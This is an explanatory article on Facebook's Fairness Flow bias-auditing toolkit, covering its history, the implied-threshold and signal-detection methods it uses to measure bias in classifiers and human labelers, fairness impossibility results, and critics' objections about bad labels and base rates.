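# Facebook's Fairness Flow, its critics, and whether platforms can audit their own AI for bias

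## What is Fairness Flow, and why did Facebook describe it in 2021?

Fairness Flow is an internal software toolkit that Facebook engineers use to compare how well a machine-learning model performs for different groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of different languages. They can also use it to check the human workers whose decisions a model learns from. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, launched the toolkit in 2018. The fullest public description is Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better*, a blog post of 31 March 2021 by Isabel Kloumann and Jonathan Tannen, two managers in the company's research organization.

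Criticism came the same day. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, who called the tool "a very standard process" and "completely insufficient". Mike Cook of Queen Mary University of London told the site that the tool only confirms that a model's output matches its input, even if the input is bad. The dispute matters because Facebook's models help decide which posts are removed and who sees a job advertisement, and outsiders cannot inspect the models.

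### One example and its terms

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) explains how Facebook measures fairness using the example of a system that looks for bullying. Human reviewers read posts and *label* each one according to whether it breaks the company's written policy. Facebook removes the posts labeled as bullying and uses the accumulated labels to train a model to recognize similar posts. This model is a *classifier*, meaning that it sorts cases into categories, here "bullying" and "not bullying". Typically, it gives each post a score, higher for posts that look more like bullying, and the system acts when the score reaches a set point, the *decision threshold*. In the paper's example, the system removes the most obvious cases automatically and passes other suspect posts to human reviewers.

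Counting the classifier's mistakes requires *ground truth*, the labels that a measurement treats as correct. When Facebook tests a model, these ordinarily come from its reviewers. To test the reviewers, it has a policy expert judge a subset of the same posts and treats the expert's answers as correct. Either set of labels can be wrong, and Facebook acknowledged that even its expert labels "can embed their own biases". Some content is also hard to label because people disagree about what it is. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the director who led Facebook's fairness work, said in ThePrint's *Facebook wants AI to screen content, but fairness issues remain* (spring 2019) that people often do not agree on whether something is false news.

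In a hypothetical example, the classifier scores 10,000 posts, of which 200 are bullying according to the ground truth. It removes 190 posts, of which 150 are bullying and 40 are harmless. The 40 harmless posts it removes are *false positives*, and the 50 bullying posts it leaves up are *false negatives*. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the system removes, 40 out of 9,800, or about 0.4%. This is easily confused with the share of removals that were mistaken, which is 40 out of 190, or 21%. The false negative rate is the share of bullying posts that the system misses, 50 out of 200, or 25%. Lowering the threshold generally catches more bullying but also removes more harmless posts, and raising it does the reverse.

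Half of these posts come from people in group A and half from people in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Bullying, by the ground truth | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Base rate | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| False negatives | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| False positives | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.58% | 0.24% | 0.41% |

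The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of a group's posts that are bullying by the ground truth. The overall false negative rate of 25% hides that the system misses twice as large a share of the bullying from group B. This is the basic argument for measuring each group separately. In *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, a shorter version of the March post, Kloumann and Tannen write that a system can perform poorly for some groups while appearing to perform well on average.

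But the table does not show that the system is unfair. Group A produces three times as much bullying as group B, and a difference in base rates can make error rates differ even when a system holds every post to the same standard. The hard statistical problem is distinguishing this effect from real bias.

### From a jobs test to an Indian election

The first version of Fairness Flow is older than Facebook's Responsible AI team, which VentureBeat credits with the tool. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, traces it to Kloumann, a research scientist from the company's core data science group. She brought it with her when she became one of the first five members of the Society and AI Lab (SAIL). Quiñonero Candela set up SAIL in April 2018, shortly after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy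 was found to have taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from their Facebook accounts. SAIL joined with a data-privacy team in 2020 to form Responsible AI.

Kloumann publicly presented Fairness Flow on 2 May 2018 at F8, Facebook's annual developer conference. The Ringer (2018) reported her saying that the company was working to "evaluate the personal and societal implications of every product that we build". She said Facebook had already connected the tool to its internal machine-learning platform so that "any engineer can plug in".

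Facebook first used Fairness Flow to test an algorithm that recommends jobs. The Ringer described this as Facebook's own internal job board. Quartz, citing a company spokesperson, described it as the algorithm that matched job seekers with companies looking to hire, which would have had a much wider reach. According to Quartz, the test examined the diversity of the training data and the quality of the recommendations for men, for women, and for people over and under 40. Facebook did not say whether it had found bias or changed anything.

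The spokesperson also told Quartz that the team had worked with four outside organizations to develop the tool: Stanford University, the Center for Social Media Responsibility, the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank) and the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust. A Brookings spokesperson said it had invited Facebook to a series of roundtables for a forthcoming paper on algorithmic bias but had not worked specifically on the tool. The Institute for Marketplace Trust, which Facebook partly funded, described numerous calls and emails after those roundtables. Facebook then confirmed that what it heard at the roundtables had informed the design. The 2021 post names the same four organizations but says Facebook consulted them, which fits the evidence better than joint development. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the four tested the tool or reviewed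 its results.

According to Hao, SAIL had little money for some months. That changed after 20 September 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero Candela to discuss bias in the company's content-moderation models. Three weeks earlier, President Donald Trump and other Republicans had stepped up their accusations that the big platforms suppressed conservative voices. AI bias became the team's first priority, and the team received the staff it needed to expand Kloumann's tool. Facebook was running thousands of models at once and had measured almost none for bias. Hao writes that Facebook shifted its priorities because it wanted to protect its growth and avoid regulation. A Facebook spokesperson disputed this and said the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

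Progress was slower than the F8 speech had implied. In a January 2019 announcement about a new AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, Facebook (2019) still listed Fairness Flow among the "new tools" it was developing, and said it could help find unintended biases in "certain models".

Two early cases are the standard examples of Facebook's fairness work, but only one clearly involved Fairness Flow. The first is Portal, a home video-calling device whose camera keeps people in frame as they move. Engadget's *Facebook has a three-part plan for making AI more 'inclusive'* reports that Lade Obamehinti, who led technical strategy for the company's augmented and virtual reality team, noticed flaws while using a pre-production unit. According to the 2020 civil rights audit of Facebook, an outside review for which the company supplied the examples, the camera tracked people of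 certain genders and skin tones less well than others. Facebook's engineers built test datasets representing a range of skin tones and genders, ran the camera's algorithm on them and used the results to improve it.

The engineers relied on written guidelines to make those datasets. The guidance was part of what Facebook's *Day 2 of F8 2019* (2019) calls "inclusive AI", a process for designing datasets and testing products. It covered skin tone, age and gender presentation for computer vision, and dialect, age and gender for voice products. The auditors' account of the case does not mention the Fairness Flow software and contains no error rates from before or after the fix. Portal is therefore weak evidence about Fairness Flow, though it is good evidence that Facebook could find and repair a gap between groups when it looked for one.

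The second case is India's general election of 2019, where Facebook did use the tool. The company wanted human reviewers to find and remove political interference, but there was far too much content for them to read. It built a classifier to estimate how likely each piece of content was to concern a civic or political issue, and sent the likeliest items to reviewers first. If the model systematically underestimated that likelihood for posts in one language, fewer of those posts would reach reviewers, and that language would get less protection than it needed without anyone intending it. Facebook ran Fairness Flow to check that the predictions were accurate across languages and regions. Synced's *AI @Facebook F8* (2019) describes the aim as calibration, adjusting the model so that a given score corresponds to the same probability in, for example, Hindi and Tamil. The auditors reported the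 purpose of the check but not its result, and in 2020 they still classed the tool as a voluntary pilot with a limited number of uses.

### March 2021

Facebook had hoped for a favorable article that month. Its AI communications director had approached Karen Hao in the spring of 2020 to offer a deeper look at the company's AI work, and she chose to write about Quiñonero Candela. She wanted to know what his team was doing about misinformation and hate speech, but she wrote that he and the communications director wanted to talk only about bias. *Fairness On The Ground*, which has sixteen authors from Facebook, including Quiñonero Candela and Kloumann, was part of the same effort. The Next Web (2021) reproduced a tweet in which Hao said that Facebook had given her an early draft, wanted the paper in her story, and timed the paper's publication to coincide with her article.

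Her article came out on 11 March. She concluded that the Responsible AI team's work, whatever it achieved on bias, was "essentially irrelevant to fixing the bigger problems of misinformation, extremism, and political polarization". She reported that engineers could use Fairness Flow to compare a face-detection model's accuracy across ages, genders and skin tones, or a speech-recognition model's accuracy across dialects and accents. She also reported that its guidelines offered four definitions of fairness to choose from and that testing was largely optional.

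Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, told Hao on Twitter the next day that her piece was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He also argued that polarization in the United States had begun before Facebook existed, and blamed cable news and talk radio. In the tweets quoted by The Next Web, he disputed her reading of the company's motives and effects but did not identify an error in what she wrote about Fairness Flow. The magazine did correct one such error, a line suggesting that Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president of global policy, had used the tool. In the same correction, it kept the statement that members of his team had invoked fairness to demand the retraining of misinformation models, in ways that contradicted Responsible AI's guidelines.

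The post about Fairness Flow followed on 31 March. Facebook described the tool's purpose as "surfacing measurements of potential statistical bias early and systematically", and said only that it was now sharing more details. VentureBeat read the post as pushing back against Hao, and The Next Web (2021), in a separate report that day, thought the timing suggested the same. That inference is reasonable but circumstantial. The post never mentions Hao, but it opens by listing misinformation and polarization, the subjects she had faulted the team for neglecting, among the effects of Facebook's AI. It then turns to fairness as one of several areas of responsibility. But Facebook was already publicizing its fairness research before her article appeared, as the timing of the paper shows, and a detailed post may have been on its way regardless.

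Facebook was candid in the post about Fairness Flow's limits. It described the tool as a diagnostic that "can’t resolve fairness concerns on its own"; that would also take ethicists, other stakeholders and research into the particular product. A gap between groups may or may not point to unfairness, and the product team has to find out which. Use of the tool was "currently optional", though Facebook encouraged it where the tool applied. The company aimed to require comprehensive fairness assessments over time, once it had developed the tools and procedures to support them, but it gave no date.

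The tool also could not analyze every type of model. Facebook had settled on recommended methods for certain *supervised* models, which learn from labeled examples, and for labels where it had enough expert answers to compare them with. According to the paper, a measure that suits a bullying classifier might be wrong for the system that ranks posts in the News Feed. Adoption also varied between teams. Instagram, which Facebook owns, had begun to attach "model cards" to its models. These documents set out how a model should be used and include a bias assessment made with Fairness Flow. The Instagram team aimed to have one for every model before the end of 2022. Facebook was only "starting to use" the tool in advertising, where the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had charged it with discrimination two years earlier.

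## How does Fairness Flow measure bias?

The core of Fairness Flow is a library of code in Python, a programming language common in machine learning. To test a model, an engineer supplies a table of examples, such as posts, with four entries for each: the model's prediction, the label, the group, and a *sampling weight*, which corrects for uneven sampling. If reviewers labeled one in ten of the suspicious posts but only one in a thousand of the rest, each ordinary post in the table must count a hundred times as much as a suspicious one. To test labelers, the engineer supplies their answers in place of the predictions and the experts' answers in place of the labels. The group entry can be hard to fill because internet platforms rarely collect information about race.

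The library splits the examples by group and calculates each measure separately. According to Facebook, it counts the examples from each group, checks how accurately the model classifies or ranks content from each, and checks whether the model systematically over- or underpredicts. It can produce a report with the results, their statistical confidence and power, and an explanation of how to read them. Power is the chance that a test of a given size would detect a real difference. It matters most for small groups, where finding no gap may only mean there were too few examples. The library can also save the results to a database so a team can keep monitoring a model after release.

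Facebook counts a model as biased if it systematically over- or underestimates the outcome for different groups, or if it applies different standards to them. It counts labelers as biased if they apply inconsistent standards to content from different groups. The post does not explain how to measure a model's "standard", but Bakalar and colleagues do.

### Product, policy and implementation

The paper separates fairness into three levels. In the bullying example, one question at the *product* level is whether software should remove posts without human review. At the *policy* level, someone has to decide what counts as bullying and whether the victim's group matters. The *implementation* level concerns whether reviewers and models apply the policy equally well for everyone.

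Fairness Flow measures only implementation, so a system that applied an unfair rule perfectly would pass. Bakalar and colleagues accept this and argue that separating implementation from policy and product goals is useful because it directs each problem to the people who can fix it. Engineers can repair a model, but only policy staff can rewrite a rule that is too narrow, and only a product's leaders can change its goals.

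The paper's method has three steps: list the system's costs and benefits for each group, decide how to trade them off, and check whether the system achieves that trade-off in practice. Fairness Flow helps with the third step, but its results mean little unless someone has already decided on the trade-off.

### From costs to a threshold

Bakalar and colleagues express the trade-off between false positives and false negatives as a single number, *c*, which measures how bad a false negative is relative to a false positive. If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, *c* is 4.

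Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. Acting on it will be a mistake with probability 1 − p, and that mistake costs 1, so the expected cost of acting is 1 − p. Leaving it alone will be a mistake with probability p, and that mistake costs c, so the expected cost is c × p. Acting is cheaper whenever 1 − p is less than c × p, which rearranges to:

p > 1/(1 + c)

The paper derives the same result with calculus. The total cost at a threshold t is FP(t) + c × FN(t), where FP(t) and FN(t) are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. Raising the threshold slightly removes some false positives and adds some false negatives. Total cost is lowest where the effects of these two changes on cost cancel out, which happens when cases at the threshold have a probability of 1/(1 + c) of being positive. The paper calls this probability the *implied threshold*.

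Their illustration is a doctor deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor can sort patients into four categories of risk but cannot tell who within a category has cancer. An untreated cancer is four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, so c is 4 and the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 1/5, or 20%. The hypothetical patients are:

| Risk of cancer | Women | Women with cancer | Men | Men with cancer | Treat? |
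|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | No |
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 | No |
| 1 in 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| All | 34 | 9 | 32 | 7 | |

The doctor misses two of the nine women with cancer, a false negative rate of 22%, and three of the seven men with cancer, a rate of 43%. The doctor uses the same 20% cutoff for everybody. The rates differ because more of the men with cancer happen to be in the low-risk categories, not because the doctor neglects men.

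One way to equalize the false negative rates is to stop treating the eight women in the 1-in-4 category. The women's rate would rise to 44%, almost exactly the men's. Six women would avoid unnecessary chemotherapy, two with cancer would go untreated, and no man would be better off. Under the agreed weighting, a missed cancer counts as much as four unnecessary treatments, so the change would prevent 6 units of harm and cause 8. Treating the twelve men in the 1-in-6 category instead would catch two more cancers, preventing 8 units of harm, but would cause 10 through unnecessary treatments. Either change leaves one group worse off by the doctor's original standard.

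The formula for the threshold contains neither the base rate nor the distribution of risk. This leads to the principle behind Facebook's measurements, that a system should apply the same implied threshold to every group if each kind of error is as harmful in one group as in another. But if the cancer were more aggressive in women, c would be higher for them and their threshold should be lower, which would widen the gap in false negative rates further.

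Both errors in the cancer example harm the patient, but on a social network they often harm different people. Wrongly filtering a post as spam mainly hurts its publisher, while missing spam hurts the people who see it. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each group. If Facebook treated a false positive as ten times as bad as a false negative, c would be 0.1 and the system should filter only posts with at least a 91% chance of being spam.

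Most systems do not start from an explicit cost ratio, so the paper also infers one from the cutoff. If cases at the cutoff have probability p of being positive, the implied cost ratio c is (1 − p)/p. A doctor who treats women down to the 1-in-4 category but men down to the 1-in-6 category has an implied ratio of 3 for women and 5 for men, as though an untreated cancer were worse in a man. If nobody intended that, there is an error somewhere, perhaps an overestimate of men's risk. With only four categories, though, the inference is imprecise. Any ratio from 3 to 5 would justify the women's cutoff and any ratio from 5 to 9 the men's, so a ratio of 5 could justify both. A continuous score allows a more precise estimate.

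### Measuring a model at its threshold

A classifier's score is *calibrated* if it can be read as a probability, so that 70% of posts scoring 0.7 really are bullying. With a calibrated score, the decision threshold and the implied threshold are the same number. Many models are not calibrated, and some produce scores outside the range of 0 to 1, so Facebook has to estimate the implied threshold from labeled posts. The estimate, which the paper calls *prevalence at the threshold*, is the share of posts scoring exactly at the decision threshold that are bullying.

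Almost no posts score exactly at the threshold, so estimating the share of bullying there requires labels from posts within a window around it. A simple average of those labels comes out too low, because bullying is rare and low scores are much more common than high ones. Most posts in the window therefore come from its lower end, where less of the content is bullying. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the share of bullying rises steadily from 40% at a score of 0.70 to 60% at 0.90. The share at the threshold is 50%, but if three quarters of the posts in the window score below 0.80, a simple average gives roughly 47%. This error alone could make two groups with different mixes of scores appear to face different standards.

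Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line through the posts in the window:

Y = β₀ + β₁(s − t) + ε

Here Y is 1 if the post is bullying and 0 if it is not, s is its score, t is the decision threshold, and ε is random error. When s equals t, the middle term is zero, so the intercept β₀ is the estimated prevalence at the threshold. Posts closer to the threshold count for more. Each post has a weight of [1 − (|s − t|/h)³]³, where h is the distance from the threshold to the edge of the window. The weight is 1 at the threshold, about 0.67 halfway to the edge and 0.02 nine tenths of the way there.

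The engineer repeats the estimate for each group and looks for a statistically significant difference. If the result were 50% for group A and 30% for group B, the system would be removing group B's posts on weaker evidence. The implied cost ratios would be 1 and 2.3, as if a missed case of bullying mattered more than twice as much when it came from group B. The calculation needs enough labeled posts from each group on both sides of the threshold, including posts the system left up. These may be hard to get for a small group whose posts rarely score near the threshold.

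### Why Facebook does not equalize error rates

Bakalar and colleagues quickly dismiss *statistical parity*, which here would mean removing the same share of each group's posts, regardless of how much bullying they contained. They take equal error rates more seriously but give three reasons for rejecting them as a default.

The first is that equal error rates usually require unequal standards. When one group produces more bullying, a single implied threshold normally gives it a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Closing the gap means being more lenient toward that group and stricter toward the other, as if bullying by the first group did less harm. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved this for pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. The rule that best balances crimes prevented against people detained uses one risk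 threshold for everyone, while the best rule with equal false positive rates uses a separate threshold for each group. Using data from Broward County, Florida, and an optimal threshold of 25%, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) calculated in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that equal false positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other. Sam Corbett-Davies later joined Facebook and co-wrote its paper, which follows the same reasoning.

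The other two reasons concern which posts are included in the rates. Harmless posts such as "Happy birthday!" enlarge the denominator of the false positive rate even though no moderation system would remove them, so a group can lower its rate by posting more of them. False negative rates can be manipulated deliberately. If Facebook promised to keep them equal across groups, bad actors could flood the platform with blatant harassment that the system catches easily. This would lower their group's false negative rate, and the system would have to become more lenient toward the group's other posts to restore equality. Prevalence at the threshold avoids both problems because it ignores posts far from the cutoff.

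### The conflict between definitions of fairness

Facebook could not have adopted every definition of fairness at once. In a post announcing the paper, Facebook (2021) noted that experts have identified dozens, many of which are mathematically incompatible. The best-known conflict emerged in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

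Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be right. For any yes-or-no classifier, the following equation holds within each group:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is now the group's base rate. PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flagged cases that really are positive. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If both groups had the same PPV and FNR, the FPR for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants.

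*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar theorem for scores. It involves three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Raghavan, too, later co-wrote the Facebook paper.

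Later work has clarified how strict the conflict is. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that many models can satisfy apparently incompatible criteria if small differences between groups are acceptable. This is compatible with the theorem, which Kleinberg and colleagues extended to approximate fairness by showing that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, showed that the conflict can disappear if people change their behavior in response to the system, because an institution can then adjust penalties until the base rates are equal. However, the same decision may then carry a heavier penalty for one group. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved a broader negative result. If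 the data for two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria of a common type and still violate another.

Facebook's criterion in effect requires that a score mean the same thing for every group, but only at the decision threshold. A calibrated model with a single threshold passes automatically. Facebook has thus accepted that groups with different base rates will usually have different error rates.

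Google made a different choice for a similar system. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier that Google used to act against content that broke a product policy. They focused on false positive rates because false positives harm users, and wrote that calibration "does not reflect the experience of users". The false positive rate for one group was 5.3 times the rate for everyone else, and for a second group it was 2.18 times. Because groups differ in how many borderline examples they produce, Beutel and colleagues also compared examples that human raters had found similarly close to breaking the policy. This adjustment explained only part of the gap. It also addresses Facebook's complaint about birthday greetings, since it compares easy posts only with other easy posts.

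LinkedIn's approach is closer to Facebook's. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Facebook's fairness work, was first author on LinkedIn's paper. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) require that when a model distributes scarce opportunities, people with the same score be equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. They apply this to the whole range of scores, whereas Facebook looks only around the decision boundary. They acknowledge that the measure may just preserve the status quo in society and could even harm underrepresented groups.

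The mathematics does not determine which of these companies is right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the choice of measure depends on how the system is used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, and calibration for a risk score that a doctor interprets. Facebook's measure is the better test of whether a system holds two groups to different standards, but it does not show which group has more of its harmless posts removed. That may matter more to someone who has lost a harmless post.

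A model can also pass Facebook's test and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores applicants' income and credit history and estimates risk from their zip code alone. If black and white applicants within each zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But if most black applicants live in zip codes with high default rates, the bank can use those scores to reject nearly all of them, including many who would have repaid. A moderation model could have the same defect by accident. It might recognize only a few common insults in one language and miss most other bullying. The posts scoring near the threshold could still contain the usual share of bullying, so the implied thresholds would match. Fairness Flow's other measures, such as accuracy by group, might reveal the problem, but only if the engineer selects them and treats the gap as a warning.

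### Measuring human labelers

A labeler answers only yes or no, so there is no score and no visible threshold. Error rates alone have the same weaknesses as before. To estimate labelers' standard, Facebook used Signal Detection Theory, which researchers developed in the 1940s and 1950s and have applied to radar operators, medical diagnosis and policing.

In this theory, a labeler who reads a post mentally adds up the evidence that it breaks the policy. The total is the *signal*, and the labeler marks the post as violating if the signal exceeds their internal threshold. The theory assumes that signals from benign posts follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and that signals from violating posts follow another of the same width but with a higher average. Labelers make mistakes where the curves overlap.

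Nobody observes the signal, so its scale is arbitrary. Bakalar and colleagues set the average for benign posts to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The false positive rate is then the part of the benign curve above the threshold, and the false negative rate is the part of the violating curve below it. Working backward from the two rates gives:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

c = [(1 − φ)/φ] × exp(−t × d′ + d′²/2)

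- **FPR** and **FNR** are the labelers' false positive and false negative rates, judged against the experts' answers.
- **Φ⁻¹** is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is 1.28, because 90% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.28.
- **t** is the labelers' threshold on the signal scale.
- **d′** ("dee-prime") is the *separation*, the distance between the averages of the two curves. The larger it is, the more easily labelers can tell violating posts from benign ones.
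- **φ** is the group's prevalence, or base rate, according to the experts' answers.
- **exp** is the exponential function.
- **c** is again the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive, in this case the ratio that would explain the labelers' decisions. The implied threshold is 1/(1 + c), as before.

The third formula comes from Bayes' rule, which combines the prevalence of violations with the strength of the evidence. The same signal therefore implies a lower probability of a violation in a group where violations are rarer.

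In the following hypothetical example, the first three rows are the data and the rest follow from the formulas:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 30% |
| Prevalence (φ) | 10% | 5% |
| Threshold on the signal scale (t) | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| Separation (d′) | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| Implied cost ratio (c) | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Implied threshold | 15% | 15% |

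For group A, t is Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. Since Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The exponential term is 0.627, and multiplying it by 0.9/0.1 gives 5.64. For group B, the exponential term is 0.297 and the multiplier is 0.95/0.05, or 19, which also gives 5.64.

Labelers flag benign posts from group A at twice the rate for group B. According to the method, though, they apply the same standard to both groups, flagging a post once the chance of a violation reaches about 15%. They need a stronger signal to flag a post from group B because violations are half as common in that group.

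Equal error rates would have pointed to bias. If labelers had the same 10% and 20% error rates for group B as for group A, with group B's prevalence still at 5%, c for group B would be 11.9 and the implied threshold 7.7%. The labelers would flag group B's posts on about half the evidence they required for group A's.

In the earlier table of 10,000 posts, the classifier missed 20% of the bullying from group A and 40% from group B. The formulas give an implied cost ratio of about 1.9 and an implied threshold of about 34% for both groups. If the assumptions about the signal hold, different base rates can account for the whole gap in miss rates.

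### Technical limits

Those assumptions are the main weakness of the labeler method. Two error rates determine t and d′ exactly, so the data always fit and cannot show whether the curves have the assumed shape. Equal width matters because a stronger signal always means a higher probability of a violation only if the two curves have the same width, as Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) proved in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*. If the widths differ, a threshold on the signal does not correspond to a single threshold on the probability.

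Bakalar and colleagues give an example in which the model fails because posts fall into three types: obviously violating, obviously benign and truly ambiguous. Two bell curves cannot represent three clusters, so the estimated threshold will be wrong. Suppose we add 10,000 birthday greetings, all of which the labelers correctly leave alone, to the 10,000 posts from group A in the example above. The labelers treat the original posts as before, but the false positive rate falls from 10% to 4.7%, the prevalence falls to 5%, c rises from 5.64 to 6.70, and the implied threshold drops from 15% to 13%. Adding 1,000 blatant violations instead, all of which the labelers catch, lowers c to 4.5 and raises the implied threshold to 18%. The estimate moves much less than the false positive rate does, but it still depends on the easy posts that Facebook wanted to exclude. A small difference in implied thresholds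 between groups is therefore weak evidence of labeler bias.

Pierson and colleagues used a more flexible model, which lets the curves vary with the circumstances of each decision. Facebook chose the simpler one so that it could use it on many labeling tasks. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, note that even flexible versions are sensitive to the exact form of the model, and they propose a test that assumes less. Applied to content moderation, it would find a stricter standard for a group only if labelers flag its posts more often *and* are right less often when they do. In the example, labelers flag 17% of group A's posts and 8% of group B's, but 47% of the flags on group A are correct against 42% for group B. Only the first condition holds for group A, so the test finds no evidence of a double standard, which is consistent with Facebook's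 method. Because it requires both conditions, the test can miss real differences. It would also find nothing in the version with equal error rates, where the implied threshold for group B was half as high.

A low d′ means that labelers have trouble telling violating posts from benign ones in a particular group, but it doesn't show why. The posts may be hard for anyone to judge, perhaps because they rely on irony or local slang. Or the labelers may not care about mistakes that affect that group and rush through its posts. That kind of bias may not show up in the cost ratio, because it need not make labelers more likely to flag posts or to leave them alone. The paper suggests that a related model, which also includes how long each decision takes, might help to separate these explanations.

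Both methods also examine one decision at a time, whereas a moderation system combines several. One model may choose which posts reviewers see, the reviewers' answers may train a second model, and that model's removals may affect which posts are available for labeling later. If the first model rarely selects posts in a certain language, the second will have few examples in that language to learn from, even if the reviewers judge every post they see by the same standard. Bakalar and colleagues say that such interactions can cause problems even when each component looks fair on its own, and that there is not yet an established way to measure them.

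## Are the critics right about what the tool measures?

Mike Cook and Os Keyes were commenting on Facebook's blog post, which Cook told VentureBeat contained "very little information" about what Fairness Flow does. The paper by Bakalar and colleagues contains much more, enough to check most of Cook and Keyes's technical objections.

### Garbage in, garbage out

Cook's complaint about bad input applies most directly to labels, because a model that reproduces bad labels will look accurate.

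In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each publish 1,000 posts, of which 100 really are bullying. Facebook's experts recognize all of the bullying but also mistake 50 harmless posts from group A for bullying, perhaps because they misread jokes in an unfamiliar dialect. A model copies the experts' answers exactly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bullying in reality | 100 | 100 |
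| Bullying according to the experts | 150 | 100 |
| Posts the model removes | 150 | 100 |
| False positive rate, measured against the experts | 0% | 0% |
| True false positive rate | 5.6% | 0% |

The tool would report no errors in either group, even though the system removes one in eighteen of group A's harmless posts and none of group B's. The check on labelers would also be wrong, because labelers who judged every post correctly would appear to miss 50 of group A's 150 violations, a false negative rate of 33%. Facebook might then retrain them to repeat the experts' mistake.

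Facebook anticipated part of this objection. It wrote in its post that comparing a model's predictions with its labels "implicitly assumes that the labels themselves are correct", so the tool has a separate check for labelers. Cook was too dismissive, because that check can catch bad labels from ordinary reviewers, though, as Facebook acknowledged, not mistakes that the experts also make.

Bad labels can also create a gap that does not exist. In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (2021), Mishra and Gorana recorded 112 students in India who spoke English as a second language and tested speech-recognition software from Amazon, Google and Microsoft against transcripts by freelancers. The software seemed to do worse with rural speakers. But the transcribers, who were urban, had corrected the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to, so the software was marked wrong when it correctly transcribed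 what the students said. The gap disappeared after the research team corrected the transcripts in two rounds. The study was small, but the same thing could happen in any audit that relies on unchecked labels.

An accurate label can also measure the wrong thing. Bakalar and colleagues describe a healthcare algorithm that used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients tended to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm understated their needs. Comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the problem. Bakalar and colleagues explicitly exclude the choice of label from their definition of label bias, and Cook's objection stands on this point.

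### Base rates and job ads

Cook also objected to a passage in which Facebook says that different error rates don't necessarily imply bias, because groups "may simply have different positive rates in the ground truth data". He took this to mean that Facebook might accept prejudice as long as it was "sufficiently systemic". He asked whether it would be reasonable to show ads for technology jobs mainly to men if mostly men click on them.

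Suppose a system shows a job ad to anyone with at least a 2% predicted chance of clicking on it. If 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women reach that level, the audience is 75% male. If the predictions are accurate, a woman and a man at the cutoff are equally likely to click, so the implied threshold is the same for both. The system therefore passes Facebook's test, and Cook was right that the test would miss the imbalance in who sees the ad.

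The paper's case for equal thresholds is much stronger for bullying than for job ads. In moderation, a single threshold means Facebook requires equally strong evidence to remove anyone's post. Clicks on a job ad are not evidence of wrongdoing or merit, and may reflect who already works in the industry, how the employer worded the ad, and whom the system has shown similar ads before.

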